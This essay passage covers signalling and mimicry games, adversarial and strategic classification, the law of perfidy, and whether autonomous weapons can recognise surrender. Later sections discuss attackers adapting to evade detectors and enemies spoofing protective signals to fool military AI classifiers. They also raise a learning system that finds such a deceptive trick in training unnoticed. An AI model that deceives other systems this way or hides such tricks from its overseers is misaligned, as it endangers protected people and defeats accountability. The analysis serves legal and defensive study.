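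When honest senders and mimics gain equally from being believed, a signal can separate them only if it burdens the mimic more, but that difference alone is not enough. The burden must exceed everything the mimic could gain, while the signal remains worthwhile for the honest sender. Raised hands don't meet this condition because they expose an impostor to danger for only a few seconds, which is hardly a greater burden than they place on a soldier who means to surrender. The law of war tries to add to the impostor's burden by punishing feigned surrender.

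### How many false surrenders can an army tolerate?

Suppose an army gains 1 by honouring a genuine surrender and loses 10 by honouring a feigned one. If a share *f* of surrenders is feigned, the average gain from honouring them is

$$(1 - f) \times 1 - f \times 10 = 1 - 11f$$

If an army gains 1 from each genuine surrender and loses 10 to each false one, it benefits from honouring surrenders as long as fewer than 1 in 11 are feigned. When 100 soldiers surrender in good faith and 10 impostors join them, the army gains 100 and loses 100, so it breaks even. With an eleventh impostor, the army does better by refusing everyone, and the 100 who surrendered in good faith lose their protection too. If each false surrender lost the army 100 instead of 10, a single impostor among the 100 would bring it to the break-even point.

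Now suppose that 50 soldiers would be willing to feign surrender. If they all did, a third of surrenders would be false and the army would stop honouring any. The impostors would then gain nothing by feigning and would stop, so the army would do better to honour surrenders again. The only stable outcome is a mixed one, in which each of the 50 feigns with probability 1/5, so that ten do on average, and the army honours some surrenders and refuses others.

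How many surrenders the army honours depends on the impostors' payoffs. If an impostor gains 4 when the army honours the signal and loses 1 when it doesn't, feigning breaks even if the army honours one surrender in five, so four in five genuine surrenders fail. If the impostor's loss rises from 1 to 16, the army can honour four in five. The number of impostors still averages ten, because it depends only on the army's payoffs. Slantchev finds the same pattern. When a weak state loses 7 instead of nothing by mobilising, weak states bluff as often as before, but the rival resists 15% of the time instead of half. In these games, a moderate penalty for imitation doesn't reduce the number of fakes, but it helps the honest because others believe them more often.

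In the mixed outcome, the army itself gains nothing from the signal, because the harm done by ten impostors cancels the benefit of 100 honest surrenders. The calculation also assumes that soldiers keep surrendering even when surrender usually fails. If half of the honest ones decided to fight on, the remaining 50 could provide cover for only five impostors. A real army also wouldn't know the share of false surrenders. It would have to guess from a few incidents and a lot of rumour, and could easily stop honouring surrenders too early or too late.

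### Butterflies and wasps

Some animals use a similar deception. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species (the mimic) looks like a poisonous or stinging one (the model), and predators that have learned to avoid the model also leave the mimic alone. Like a hostile soldier posing as a civilian, the mimic depends on an observer that would attack if it knew the truth but has reason to avoid attacking the wrong target. A bird that makes this mistake may be stung or poisoned, while an army may kill a civilian.

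*How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes why mimicry should work less well as it spreads, because too many mimics reduce the signal's value. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, tested this in two tropical forests. They put out paper butterflies with plasticine bodies for four days and counted the ones with beak marks. At each site they used 500 replicas of a butterfly that is probably toxic, 500 of a similar-looking species that is probably edible, and 500 of an edible species as a control.

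| | Models and mimics recorded | Models attacked | Mimics attacked | Edible controls attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 84 and 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Costa Rica | 36 and 22 | 6.0% | 11.2% | 10.4% |

In Ecuador, where mimics were rare, birds attacked model and mimic about equally. In Costa Rica, they attacked the mimic almost twice as often as the model, and about as often as the edible control. This fits the theory, but comparing two forests can't establish the cause. Birds in Ecuador attacked every kind of replica less, perhaps because there were fewer birds or more other food. Models were also scarcer in Costa Rica, and a simulation in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* suggests that the number of models matters, not their ratio to mimics. The break-even point also varies. In a 1960 experiment by Brower, cited by Finkbeiner and colleagues, mimics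 kept some protection from starlings even when they made up 60% of the prey.

The Costa Rican birds also told the two species apart, which the surrender game rules out. The mimic's white wing bands are slightly different. A bird has little reason to look closely when almost everything with that pattern is toxic, but it has more reason when a third of the animals with it are food. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, found that birds can be very good at this. They printed insects ranging from fly to wasp and fixed them to the lids of small dishes, with a mealworm in every dish except those marked with a true wasp. After about ten days, wild great tits distinguished even the mimics that were three-quarters wasp from true wasps, whose dishes they opened last. Crab spiders and mantises were worse at telling such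 insects apart.

An imitation may therefore be perfect for one observer and poor for another, and observers can get better at detecting it. But soldiers who turn a car away usually learn nothing about the driver, whereas the great tits found out what was in a dish as soon as they opened it.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023), people played the predator and got either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration when they "attacked" a model. The results were consistent with the theory that poorer mimics can survive when mistakes do more harm to the predator. An army that punishes its soldiers severely for shooting civilians should expect something similar, since the soldiers will give more people the benefit of the doubt and cruder impostors will get through, though the policy may well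 be worth that risk.

### An attacker who adapts to the detector

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models behaviour as many possible patterns rather than a single signal. A defender faces someone who is an attacker with probability *p*. Normal users don't act strategically, and show each pattern *v* with a fixed probability *N(v)*. An attacker chooses a pattern, receives its reward, and loses *D* if the defender flags it. The defender chooses which patterns to flag, loses whatever the attacker gains, and loses a further *F* for each false alarm.

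Usually neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the defender always flagged the same patterns, the attacker would use the most rewarding pattern just outside them. If the attacker always used one pattern, the defender would flag it. Both therefore have to randomise. The defender will flag a pattern only some of the time if the expected benefit of flagging it equals the expected cost:

$$p \times A(v) \times D = (1 - p) \times N(v) \times F$$

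Here *A(v)* is the probability that an attacker chooses the pattern. Everything else in the equation is fixed, so *A(v)* must be proportional to *N(v)*. The attacker therefore copies the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the patterns with the highest rewards. Among people who show any one of these patterns, the share of attackers is *F*/(*F* + *D*). If the defender loses 1 from a false alarm and gains 10 from catching an attacker, the share is 1 in 11, as in the surrender game. The share is the same for every such pattern, so knowing which one a person shows doesn't help the defender judge whether that person is an attacker.

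In the main numerical example, one user in five is an attacker. Normal users access a valuable target 20 times out of a possible 100 on average. An attacker gains 1 per access and loses 120 if flagged, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. By the formulas in the paper, attackers access the target at least 23 times, which about a quarter of normal users also do. The defender never flags a user with 23 accesses, and the chance of a flag rises by 1/120 with each further access, so each one earns the attacker 1 and adds 1 to the expected penalty. Slightly more than half of the users with 24 accesses are attackers, but the losses from false alarms are large enough that the defender gains nothing by flagging them all.

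The defender can't reliably tell who the attackers are, but the defence still works in another sense, because the risk of being flagged makes most attackers hold back. With nobody watching, an attacker would access the target 100 times and gain 100. In equilibrium, the attacker's expected payoff is only 23.

The model assumes that attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them, which isn't true of every kind of attack. The assumption is reasonable for a fraudulent app that makes money before the store removes it, but Dritsoula and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them. It also fails when a sentry stops a bomb from going off. The model further assumes that both sides know all the costs. And while it makes sense to choose at random which accounts to investigate, it would be much harder to defend shooting at cars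 at random.

### Why past attackers make a detector look better than it is

A detector trained on past attackers learns how they behaved before it existed. If it relies on something attackers can change, they will change it, and the detector will be less accurate in use than on old records. In a second experiment, Dritsoula and colleagues let the defender observe an additional feature, the proportion of a user's attempted connections that fail. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about the new feature, then fell once the attacker found out and adapted. The defender was still better off than with one feature, but the benefit was "greatly diminished". A test on historical data measures only the first stage, before anyone has reacted. Likewise, the buried scale at the checkpoint cut the smallest possible sum of the error rates from 0.8 to 0.47, but only for attackers who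 didn't know it was there.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study a version of the game in which the rule is public. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books. In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, then changes their own features to get accepted whenever the change costs less than acceptance is worth. Jury wants to classify people by what they were like before the change.

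Jury can often anticipate the response. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 50 books, and any family would buy up to 20 more to get a place. The school should demand 70. Families who start with 50 or more can reach that number, and the rest won't. The school ends up with exactly the children it wanted, but families with 50 to 69 books have to buy some they don't need. In practice, some honest people also fail. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to resist gaming can wrongly reject people, and that nobody has found an adequate solution.

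Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily change a message's length but loses money by removing a link, since the link is often the purpose of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers gamed the system only slightly. The researchers simulated the spammers' behaviour using costs they call "rather arbitrary", so the experiment isn't evidence of how quickly real spammers adapt. Dritsoula and colleagues cite a study of real security systems by Sommer and Paxson, who found that the most common pitfall was attackers adjusting their activity to avoid detection.

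More recent work looks for rules that withstand imitation better. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) finds that a rule with two cut-offs can make intermediate behaviour unattractive, so that people sort themselves into groups that are easier to tell apart. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that declining to classify some cases can deter manipulation by making it harder, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes the risk of an audit as a further deterrent. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

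Publishing a rule helps harmless people to meet it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that gaming harms the classifier only when the person should have been rejected. If harmless drivers learn that soldiers are suspicious of cars that don't stop, more of them will stop and fewer will get hurt. But raising the standard, as the school did, won't work at a checkpoint, because it relies on unsuitable families having to change more to meet the standard, and a hostile driver can stop as easily as a harmless one.

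### What imitation costs the imitator

Mimics can copy only the behaviour they know observers are looking at, so Dritsoula and colleagues say the most successful feature is one the attacker doesn't know about. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because the details may leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Both are probably right over different periods, because a secret feature helps until attackers discover it. They are likely to discover it sooner if the detector classifies thousands of cases a day than if it classifies one a month.

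Anyone who behaves exactly like a harmless person does no harm while doing so, and must eventually behave differently to achieve a hostile aim. This seriously constrains people whose gains come in small amounts over a long time, such as fraudsters and spammers, because taking more makes them easier to spot.

Having to imitate the harmless hardly constrains a suicide bomber. Stopping at the signal delays the attack by a few seconds, and the bomb does just as much damage afterwards. The same is true of a soldier who raises his hands while hiding a grenade. When all the harm comes from one act at the end, everything before it can be ordinary. The targets' safety then depends on how much time passes between the first sign of the attack, such as a hand moving towards the grenade, and the explosion.

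An infiltrator's delay before attacking can help or harm the target. It gives the plan time to leak and the infiltrator time to lose the opportunity or have second thoughts. The infiltrator may also have to do a lot of useful work to keep up the pretence. Suppose a day's honest work is worth 1 to an employer and the betrayal causes a loss of 10 whenever it happens. An infiltrator who waits eleven days then leaves the employer slightly better off. But employers tend to give people they trust more access, and if the possible damage grows by more than 1 a day, each day of good behaviour leaves the employer worse off in the end.

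## Why does the law of war forbid feigned surrender, and does the ban keep signals believable?

The law of war tries to deter feigned surrender by making it a crime to pretend to surrender and then attack. As in the previous section's surrender game, a stronger deterrent can let an army honour more of the surrenders it sees, even though it doesn't make false surrenders look any different from real ones.

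### What Article 37 forbids

Article 37 of the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, known as Additional Protocol I, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy "by resort to perfidy", which means inviting the enemy's confidence in a legal protection with intent to betray it. The enemy may believe that they must protect someone, as when soldiers hold their fire because a man has raised his hands, or that they are protected themselves, as when an officer walks out to negotiate under a white flag. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the protection must come from the law of war itself, not just from morality or another body of law.

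The article gives four examples: feigning surrender or a wish to negotiate under a flag of truce, feigning incapacity through wounds or sickness, feigning civilian status, and feigning protection with the signs, emblems or uniforms of the United Nations or of a state outside the conflict. The drafters had trouble with civilian status because wearing a uniform would be close to suicide for some guerrillas. Under a compromise in Article 44, fighters who can't distinguish themselves from civilians don't commit perfidy as long as they carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack.

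Article 37 still permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A ruse can mislead an enemy as thoroughly as perfidy and kill as many people, but it doesn't exploit the enemy's respect for a legal protection. In *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015) consider an underwater drone that looks and swims like a fish. They regard the disguise as closer to camouflage than to perfidy, because animals have no special protection in war. But they would want a ground robot with a roughly human shape to wear a uniform, because without one it would endanger civilians.

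Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when it leads to an enemy's death, injury or capture. Someone who uses a false surrender to blow up an empty tank has not broken this rule. Other rules cover some of these cases. Article 38, for example, bans improper use of the white flag, the red cross and other protective emblems, whatever the result. Sean Price explained in a 2020 article on perfidy in cyberspace that soldiers who send out a party under a white flag only to delay the enemy break the rule on flags but not the one on perfidy. Raised hands and civilian clothes are not emblems, so the rule against perfidy is their main protection.

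Lawyers disagree about how directly the trick must cause the harm. Corn, in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), cites a commentary on the Protocol that requires a close connection. If a soldier feigns injury as an early step in a plan that ends in an ambush, the commentary doesn't count the deaths as perfidious killing. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also requires a close connection but gives an example that stretches over days. One side emails an offer to surrender at a certain place, then ambushes the unit that comes to accept it. Price notes that this is perfidy even if nobody in the ambushed unit knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent the unit. Henderson and colleagues find no definite requirement in the law for a close connection.

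### Killing, wounding and capture

Article 23 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", without defining the word. Henderson and colleagues explain that it still applies alongside the Protocol, and it is the main treaty rule for states that never joined the Protocol. US law makes a breach of Article 23 a war crime, according to the University of Nottingham's *Killing or wounding treacherously individuals belonging to the hostile nation or army*. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), uses the same phrase. The court's list of elements describes treachery in much the same terms as Article 37 uses for perfidy, but covers only killing and injury.

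Customary law binds even states outside the Protocol, but the ICRC and the US military differ on whether its rule against perfidy also covers capture. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes capture, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Under the US military's manual, inviting the enemy's trust in order to capture people may be lawful. In 2008, Colombian forces freed hostages held by the FARC, a guerrilla group, and captured rebel leaders by arriving in a white helicopter and pretending to work for a humanitarian organisation. Capturing the leaders this way looks like prohibited perfidy under the ICRC's version of the rule, but not under the American one.

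Watts, in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), argues that states have narrowed the ban too far, turning a broad principle of honourable fighting that any soldier could understand into a list of technical elements better suited to legal advisers and courts. Price defends the precision because, in Price's view, if the law banned "treachery" without defining it, soldiers would have to rely on their sense of fairness to tell a crime from a clever ruse, and nobody could enforce the rule. Price is probably right that trials need precise rules, but few cases reach trial, and a soldier who has to act in seconds needs a broad principle of the kind Watts describes.

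### Why the law protects the signal

Price sees two purposes in the ban. It keeps some communication between enemies reliable, so that a war can end before one side annihilates the other. More importantly, it assures soldiers that nobody may lawfully use their respect for civilians and other protected people to harm them. Watts describes the law of war as a "medium of exchange between combatants" and warns that even one act of perfidy can permanently destroy the trust it depends on. That seems too strong as a general claim. In the surrender game, one impostor among 100 honest soldiers was enough to destroy that trust only when one false surrender did as much harm as 100 genuine ones did good, although rumours can make one incident look like many.

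The soldier who has to decide whether to accept a surrender bears most of the risk. The historian Niall Ferguson called this the "captor's dilemma" in a 2004 paper, which *Niall Ferguson's Political Economy Approach to Prisoner Taking and Prisoner Killing* (Dollery and Parsons, 2007) sets out and criticises. The army gets most of the benefits of taking prisoners, who can provide information and labour, serve as hostages, and encourage their comrades to give up too. But the person surrendering may be bluffing and could kill the captor moments later, and escorting prisoners to the rear is often dangerous and leaves fewer soldiers at the front.

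Suppose accepting a surrender gives the captor a 1% chance of being killed. Shooting the prisoner removes that risk but makes the enemy fight harder, which raises the risk to each of the army's 1,000 soldiers, including the captor, by 0.01 percentage points. The captor's own risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the army loses an average of 0.1 lives to save 0.01. An army that wants its soldiers to take prisoners therefore has to overcome their own interest in shooting, and every false surrender makes this harder.

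Ferguson used the dilemma to help explain why German and Japanese soldiers fought on in the Second World War long after they had any hope of winning. Soldiers who expected to be killed if they surrendered had little reason to try. Dollery and Parsons accept part of this, but point out that hundreds of thousands of Axis soldiers surrendered in Tunisia, and many more in France. In the Pacific, determined American efforts to persuade Japanese soldiers to surrender had little success until the emperor announced defeat. Dollery and Parsons conclude that the theory fully fits only the Eastern Front. Credible signals of surrender may save lives, but only if soldiers are willing to use them.

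The political scientist James Morrow describes the laws of war as an equilibrium in which each side complies because it expects the other to comply too, and to retaliate against breaches. A treaty helps by settling in advance what both sides will treat as a breach.

A game that Dollery and Parsons take from the political scientist Robert Axelrod shows when such restraint can last. Each side gets 3 per round if both show restraint and 1 if neither does. If only one side breaks faith, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, breaking faith always pays. Now suppose that the game continues after each round with probability *w*, and that one breach ends all restraint for good. Keeping faith is worth at least as much as a breach if

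$$\frac{3}{1-w} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}$$

which is true when *w* is at least 1/2. Axelrod used the game to explain informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War, where the same units faced each other across the trenches for long periods.

A soldier who feigns surrender and the enemy he deceives usually meet only once, so neither has to worry about meeting again, but their armies do. If an army lets its soldiers feign surrender, the enemy may stop accepting their genuine surrenders. The army therefore has a reason to punish perfidy in its own ranks, even when the trick works. That reason is much weaker for an army that expects to be destroyed soon, or for a group whose fighters don't plan to survive.

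### Should a failed trick be a crime?

If an impostor's grenade fails to explode, nobody dies and the impostor has not breached Article 37. Corn considers this illogical, because the damage to trust is the same. A soldier who survives by luck will be just as suspicious of the next person in civilian clothes as one who saw a friend die. A superior who ordered the failed attack may also escape responsibility.

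The failed impostor may not face any other charge either. Prisoners of war have combatant immunity, so their captors can't prosecute them under ordinary criminal law for acts that the law of war allows, including trying to kill enemy soldiers. A captive who fought out of uniform can lose this immunity, but Corn explains that most authorities don't consider fighting out of uniform a war crime in itself. Some states grant prisoner-of-war status to every member of an enemy's armed forces, in or out of uniform. A soldier captured by one of these states after pretending to be a civilian and trying to kill someone could go unpunished. Corn therefore proposes making attempted perfidy a crime.

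The surrender game supports this. With the impostor's original payoffs, a gain of 4 or a loss of 1, the army can honour up to one surrender in five without making feigned surrender worthwhile. If prosecution lowers an impostor's payoff by an average of 2, but only when the trick works, the army can honour one in three. If impostors also expect to lose 2 when the trick fails, it can honour three in five. This calculation overstates the law's effect, however, because impostors whose trick fails are often killed before anyone can charge them.

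Corn cites as a precedent the Rome Statute's rule on attempts, which makes people liable for attempting any of the Statute's crimes if they take a "substantial step" towards carrying it out. On its face, the rule already covers a failed treacherous killing, at least where the ICC has jurisdiction, so the gap lies mainly in Article 37 and in national law. Corn expects prosecutions to remain rare and considers commanders' duty to prevent such conduct more important. That duty seems the likelier way for the proposal to have an effect, because a commander can forbid soldiers to pose as civilians without waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt.

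### Proving what someone meant

Intent is part of the definition of perfidy, so a court has to decide whether a soldier who surrendered meant to betray his captors, which the captors themselves couldn't tell. Suppose two soldiers surrender in different places and behave alike until each seizes a rifle and kills a guard. One had meant to surrender but panicked after seeing a guard shoot another prisoner, while the other had planned the killing from the start. Only the soldier who planned it invited the guards' confidence with intent to betray it.

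A court has time and can often find evidence the guards lacked, such as orders, messages, a hidden weapon or other prisoners' testimony. The Case Matrix Network, which breaks ICC crimes down into what prosecutors must prove, asks for evidence that the accused feigned the protected condition, for instance by pretending to be wounded. Henderson and colleagues say the law doesn't make clear whether intent to betray should be judged objectively or subjectively. An objective test, based on how the conduct would look to a reasonable observer, would be easier to apply but might convict a soldier who panicked.

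Corn's proposal would make intent matter even more. If an armed infiltrator dressed as a civilian comes through the main gate of a military compound and is caught inside, there is strong evidence of a plan to betray. There is no such evidence when a spy is caught gathering information in civilian clothes, even if the information would have helped others to kill. Corn acknowledges that intent is easier to infer the closer the conduct comes to causing harm. Attempts that stop early therefore leave less evidence of intent, and punishing more of them would risk punishing people who were only hiding.

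People can also infer perfidy from little more than a disastrous outcome. In 1941 the Australian warship *Sydney* came so close to the disguised German raider *Kormoran* that it lost every advantage, and *Kormoran* sank it. For almost sixty years, theorists argued that no sensible captain would have gone so close unless the Germans had faked a surrender, a medical emergency or something similar. Henderson and colleagues report that a commission of inquiry spent 34 pages of its 2009 report on these theories and found no evidence for any of them. Even proof of a disguise would not have established perfidy, because a warship may lawfully fly a false flag as long as it raises its own before opening fire.

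### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. They killed 11 people, two of them in a second strike on survivors clinging to the wreckage. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) relays a New York Times report, citing officials briefed on the attack, that the aircraft was painted to look civilian. It carried its weapons inside the fuselage and reportedly flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Its transponder, a radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, was reportedly sending a military code.

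Several legal specialists told the newspapers that this could be perfidy. One argued that it was a war crime under the law of armed conflict if the disguise tricked people on the boat into failing to flee or surrender. Others said the transponder made no difference, because the people on board probably couldn't receive its signal. Human Rights Watch argued that even if the administration were right that it was fighting a war, using a disguised aircraft would show that the military's internal safeguards had failed.

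*Perfidious planes?*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, replies that there is no evidence of intent to betray anyone's confidence. The Pentagon denied the allegation. The post questions why an aircraft crew that wanted to pass as civilian would broadcast a military identity, when traffickers had reportedly begun to import scanners to detect government drones. The boat was no threat to the aircraft and couldn't have outrun it. According to a source in an earlier New York Times article, the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft stalking them and turned round. The post adds that a plane can look civilian without having any legal protection, and that the people on the boat might have taken it for one of the traffickers' own.

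An analysis in Just Security also concludes that the attack wasn't perfidy, though it was clearly unlawful on other grounds. It gives the same reason, that US forces didn't need a trick, and adds that they may have been targeting the boat and its drugs rather than trying to kill the people aboard, in which case the ban arguably wouldn't apply. This last argument is hard to reconcile with the second strike, which killed the two survivors.

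The transponder is probably the best evidence against a plan to deceive, but it is weaker than the Duke post suggests. A crew might broadcast a military code to other aircraft and still rely on the paint to fool people in a boat. The lack of an obvious motive doesn't settle much either. Just Security finds it difficult to see any operational merit in using a civilian-looking aircraft, so the choice needs some explanation, and key details remain classified. The public evidence doesn't show the intent that a conviction for perfidy would require. The government whose forces carried out the attack holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the planning documents and the reasons for choosing the aircraft.

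The rule against perfidy applies only in an armed conflict. The administration says it is fighting one against criminal groups, which, if correct, would make the rule apply. Just Security disagrees, because the gangs are not organised armed groups in the legal sense and the violence was not intense enough. On that view, the attack violated the right to life and may have been murder, but it can't have been perfidy. Human Rights Watch calls the boat attacks extrajudicial executions. The Duke post criticises major newspapers for rarely quoting experts who think there is a conflict, and notes that the newspapers' accusation of perfidy depends on those experts being right.

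If the law of war did apply, Just Security considers a different breach more likely. Only military aircraft may carry out attacks, and most of the manuals it cites define a military aircraft partly by its markings. Investigators could establish whether an aircraft had markings without knowing what anyone intended. But experts disagree about whether the rule applies to conflicts with non-state groups, the US manual defines military aircraft more loosely, and the Duke post denies that the law requires any particular paint scheme.

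### Can anyone betray a machine's confidence?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* considers an attack on a person's pacemaker. In Price's version, an enemy sends malware to the pacemakers of senior American officials. The devices accept it as an update from the manufacturer, then malfunction on command and kill some of the officials, although no person is deceived. Most of the manual's experts thought that such an attack would be perfidy, but the others disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement".

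Price sides with the minority. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something, and computers store and process information but have no beliefs. An adversary is a person or a group of people, because nobody can kill or injure an object. The US rules for military commissions likewise refer to the confidence or belief of "persons".

Price also thinks extending the ban to machines would be a mistake. The private sector owns more than 90% of the networks and infrastructure of cyberspace, so militaries have to hide their code among civilian code to avoid detection. On land, the law distinguishes a soldier who blends into a city's walls from one who pretends to be a civilian in a crowd. That distinction seldom exists online, and a ban on disguising military code as civilian code to deceive a computer could outlaw much of cyber warfare. Price argues existing rules are enough because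 they already protect hospitals' computer systems, restrict harm to civilians and cover emails that deceive people.

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, writing for the Lieber Institute in June 2026, start from a different case, in which one machine deceives another. An army's surveillance system spots an unmanned convoy at dusk. The vehicles broadcast humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies them as medical, and a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches armed drones and kills some of the army's soldiers.

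White and colleagues propose to define reliance by its effect on behaviour. A system has relied on a false signal of protection if the signal leads it to hold fire as the law requires, whether or not the system believes anything. The intent to betray must still come from the people who designed or used the deceiving machine. White and colleagues consider this a fair reading of the existing ban, whose purpose is to keep protective signals working, not to protect anyone's feelings of trust.

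Their main argument is what they call the compliance paradox. The more faithfully a system honours protective signals, the more an enemy can gain by faking them. If the law allowed this, armies would have a reason to build systems that ignore the signals. The surrender game shows how strong that reason could be. A machine that honours every surrender removes the threat of refusal, the only thing that deterred impostors. All 50 potential impostors would then feign surrender, and the army would lose five times as much from them as it gained from the 100 honest soldiers.

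The paradox also makes a well-disciplined human army vulnerable, but an enemy can probe a machine until it finds a signal that works, then use that signal against every copy. White and colleagues reject the suggestion that AI is safer because it has no emotional response to a wounded soldier. An enemy exploits how consistently it follows rules. Software does have an advantage, because an army can correct every copy once it discovers the trick, though perhaps only after an attack.

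The two cases differ because only the system that watched the convoy was applying the law of war. It held its fire because its designers had built a legal duty into it, whereas Price's pacemaker accepted a software update and was not deciding whether to spare anyone. One can therefore call the convoy attack perfidy without saying the same of the pacemaker attack, or of every program that hides among civilian code. This distinction avoids most of the practical problems that worry Price, but it does not resolve the objection about the word "believe".

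The choice may matter less than it seems for the convoy as described, because someone probably read "medical" on a screen or chose to rely on the system, and an ICC prosecutor could try to show that the attackers deceived that person. Article 38 also bans the misuse of recognised protective signals, whether or not anyone believes them. The gap is clearest when there is no recognised signal and no human is watching. White and colleagues describe a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but that an enemy's classifier identifies as a medical convoy. It contains no emblem and deceives no one directly, but it exploits the same legal restraint. If Price's reading is correct, the rule against perfidy doesn't cover it.

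Intent would be harder to prove with a learning system than with a human impostor. A state could say that its system had found the trick during training and that nobody had planned or noticed it. To test this claim, investigators would need access to the system and its design history, which the state might refuse to give. If the claim were true, there would be no deliberate deception of the kind White and colleagues have in mind. They leave open how the law should treat a state that deploys a learning system without checking whether it might discover such a trick.

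## Can a machine recognise surrender?

An autonomous weapon may have to recognise a genuine signal of surrender, such as a soldier's raised hands. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender and commit no hostile act. It covers people whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat* and anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such, so an attacker who fails to notice a white flag can break the rule.

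The matching war crime is narrower because it requires the attacker to know that the victim is *hors de combat*, as Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*. A drone has no knowledge in the legal sense. If it kills a soldier with raised hands while no human is watching, the attack may breach Article 41 even though nobody had the knowledge the crime requires.

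### Three intentions

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) argues that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognise surrender even if they can tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon might find soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. It is much harder to detect that the same soldiers have dropped their firearms, left cover and raised their hands, because the weapon has to recognise what people are doing.

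The signs also vary with context. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the vehicle. A submarine crew may surface and fly a white flag, or announce its surrender by underwater telephone. Conventions differ between countries and kinds of unit, and the two sides in a war may not share them. Sparrow therefore considers recognising surrender to be fundamentally a matter of recognising intentions.

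On this account, soldiers who surrender intend three things: to stop fighting and place themselves under the enemy's control, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. Sparrow includes the third intention because surrendering resembles making a promise. Under the right conditions, giving the signal is itself the act of surrender, and it turns a lawful target into a protected person. A soldier who decides in a bunker to give up and tells only a friend has therefore not yet surrendered.

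One condition of surrender is that the soldier really means to stop fighting, so Sparrow thinks a machine must also tell real surrenders from feigned ones. Otherwise soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. If a unit opened fire as soon as the drone broke off its attack, the machine could plausibly detect that the unit had broken its surrender. But to justify attacking the unit if it then raised its hands again, one would have to be very confident that both surrenders were deliberate tricks.

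A drone also can't take prisoners. Soldiers might surrender to one knowing that it would soon fly away. If no crewed unit was near enough to take them into custody, Sparrow thinks they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. They would have betrayed no one, but an enemy who met them later might well think the surrender had been a trick. Sparrow warns that armies could come to suspect every surrender to a machine.

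Sparrow thinks the duty to recognise surrender remains even when a force is unable to accept it. Others hold that nobody can surrender to such a force, so a drone would have no surrenders to recognise. On that view, sending a drone to hunt soldiers would be hard to reconcile with the ban on ordering that there be no survivors.

Sparrow expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for machines for perhaps several decades, but saw no reason why it should be impossible in principle. If people can do it, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could too. This seems right about recognising the signal, but the argument doesn't extend to judging whether the signal is sincere, because people can't do that either when real and feigned surrenders look the same.

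### How reliable must the machine be?

People often fail to recognise surrender, so it isn't obvious how reliably a machine should have to recognise it. Sparrow describes three possible standards: how well soldiers actually do, how well we could expect them to do if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection.

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that soldiers in the field attack 20 of every 100 enemies who have surrendered, sometimes because they don't bother to check. Soldiers who took reasonable care would attack 5. A machine that attacked 10 would be better than the soldiers in the field but worse than careful ones. Anyone who judges weapons by their consequences should welcome it, because using it in place of soldiers would spare 10 people in every 100. Someone who believes that each surrendering person has a right to reasonable care should reject it, because an army owes that person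 the same care when it sends a machine.

Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards, but thinks one could argue for requiring near perfection because there is "no obvious upper limit" on how well a machine could recognise objects or intentions. However, the overlap between real and feigned surrenders does limit how well a machine could recognise intentions. Where the two look the same, a machine that almost never attacked a genuine surrender would have to honour feigned ones too.

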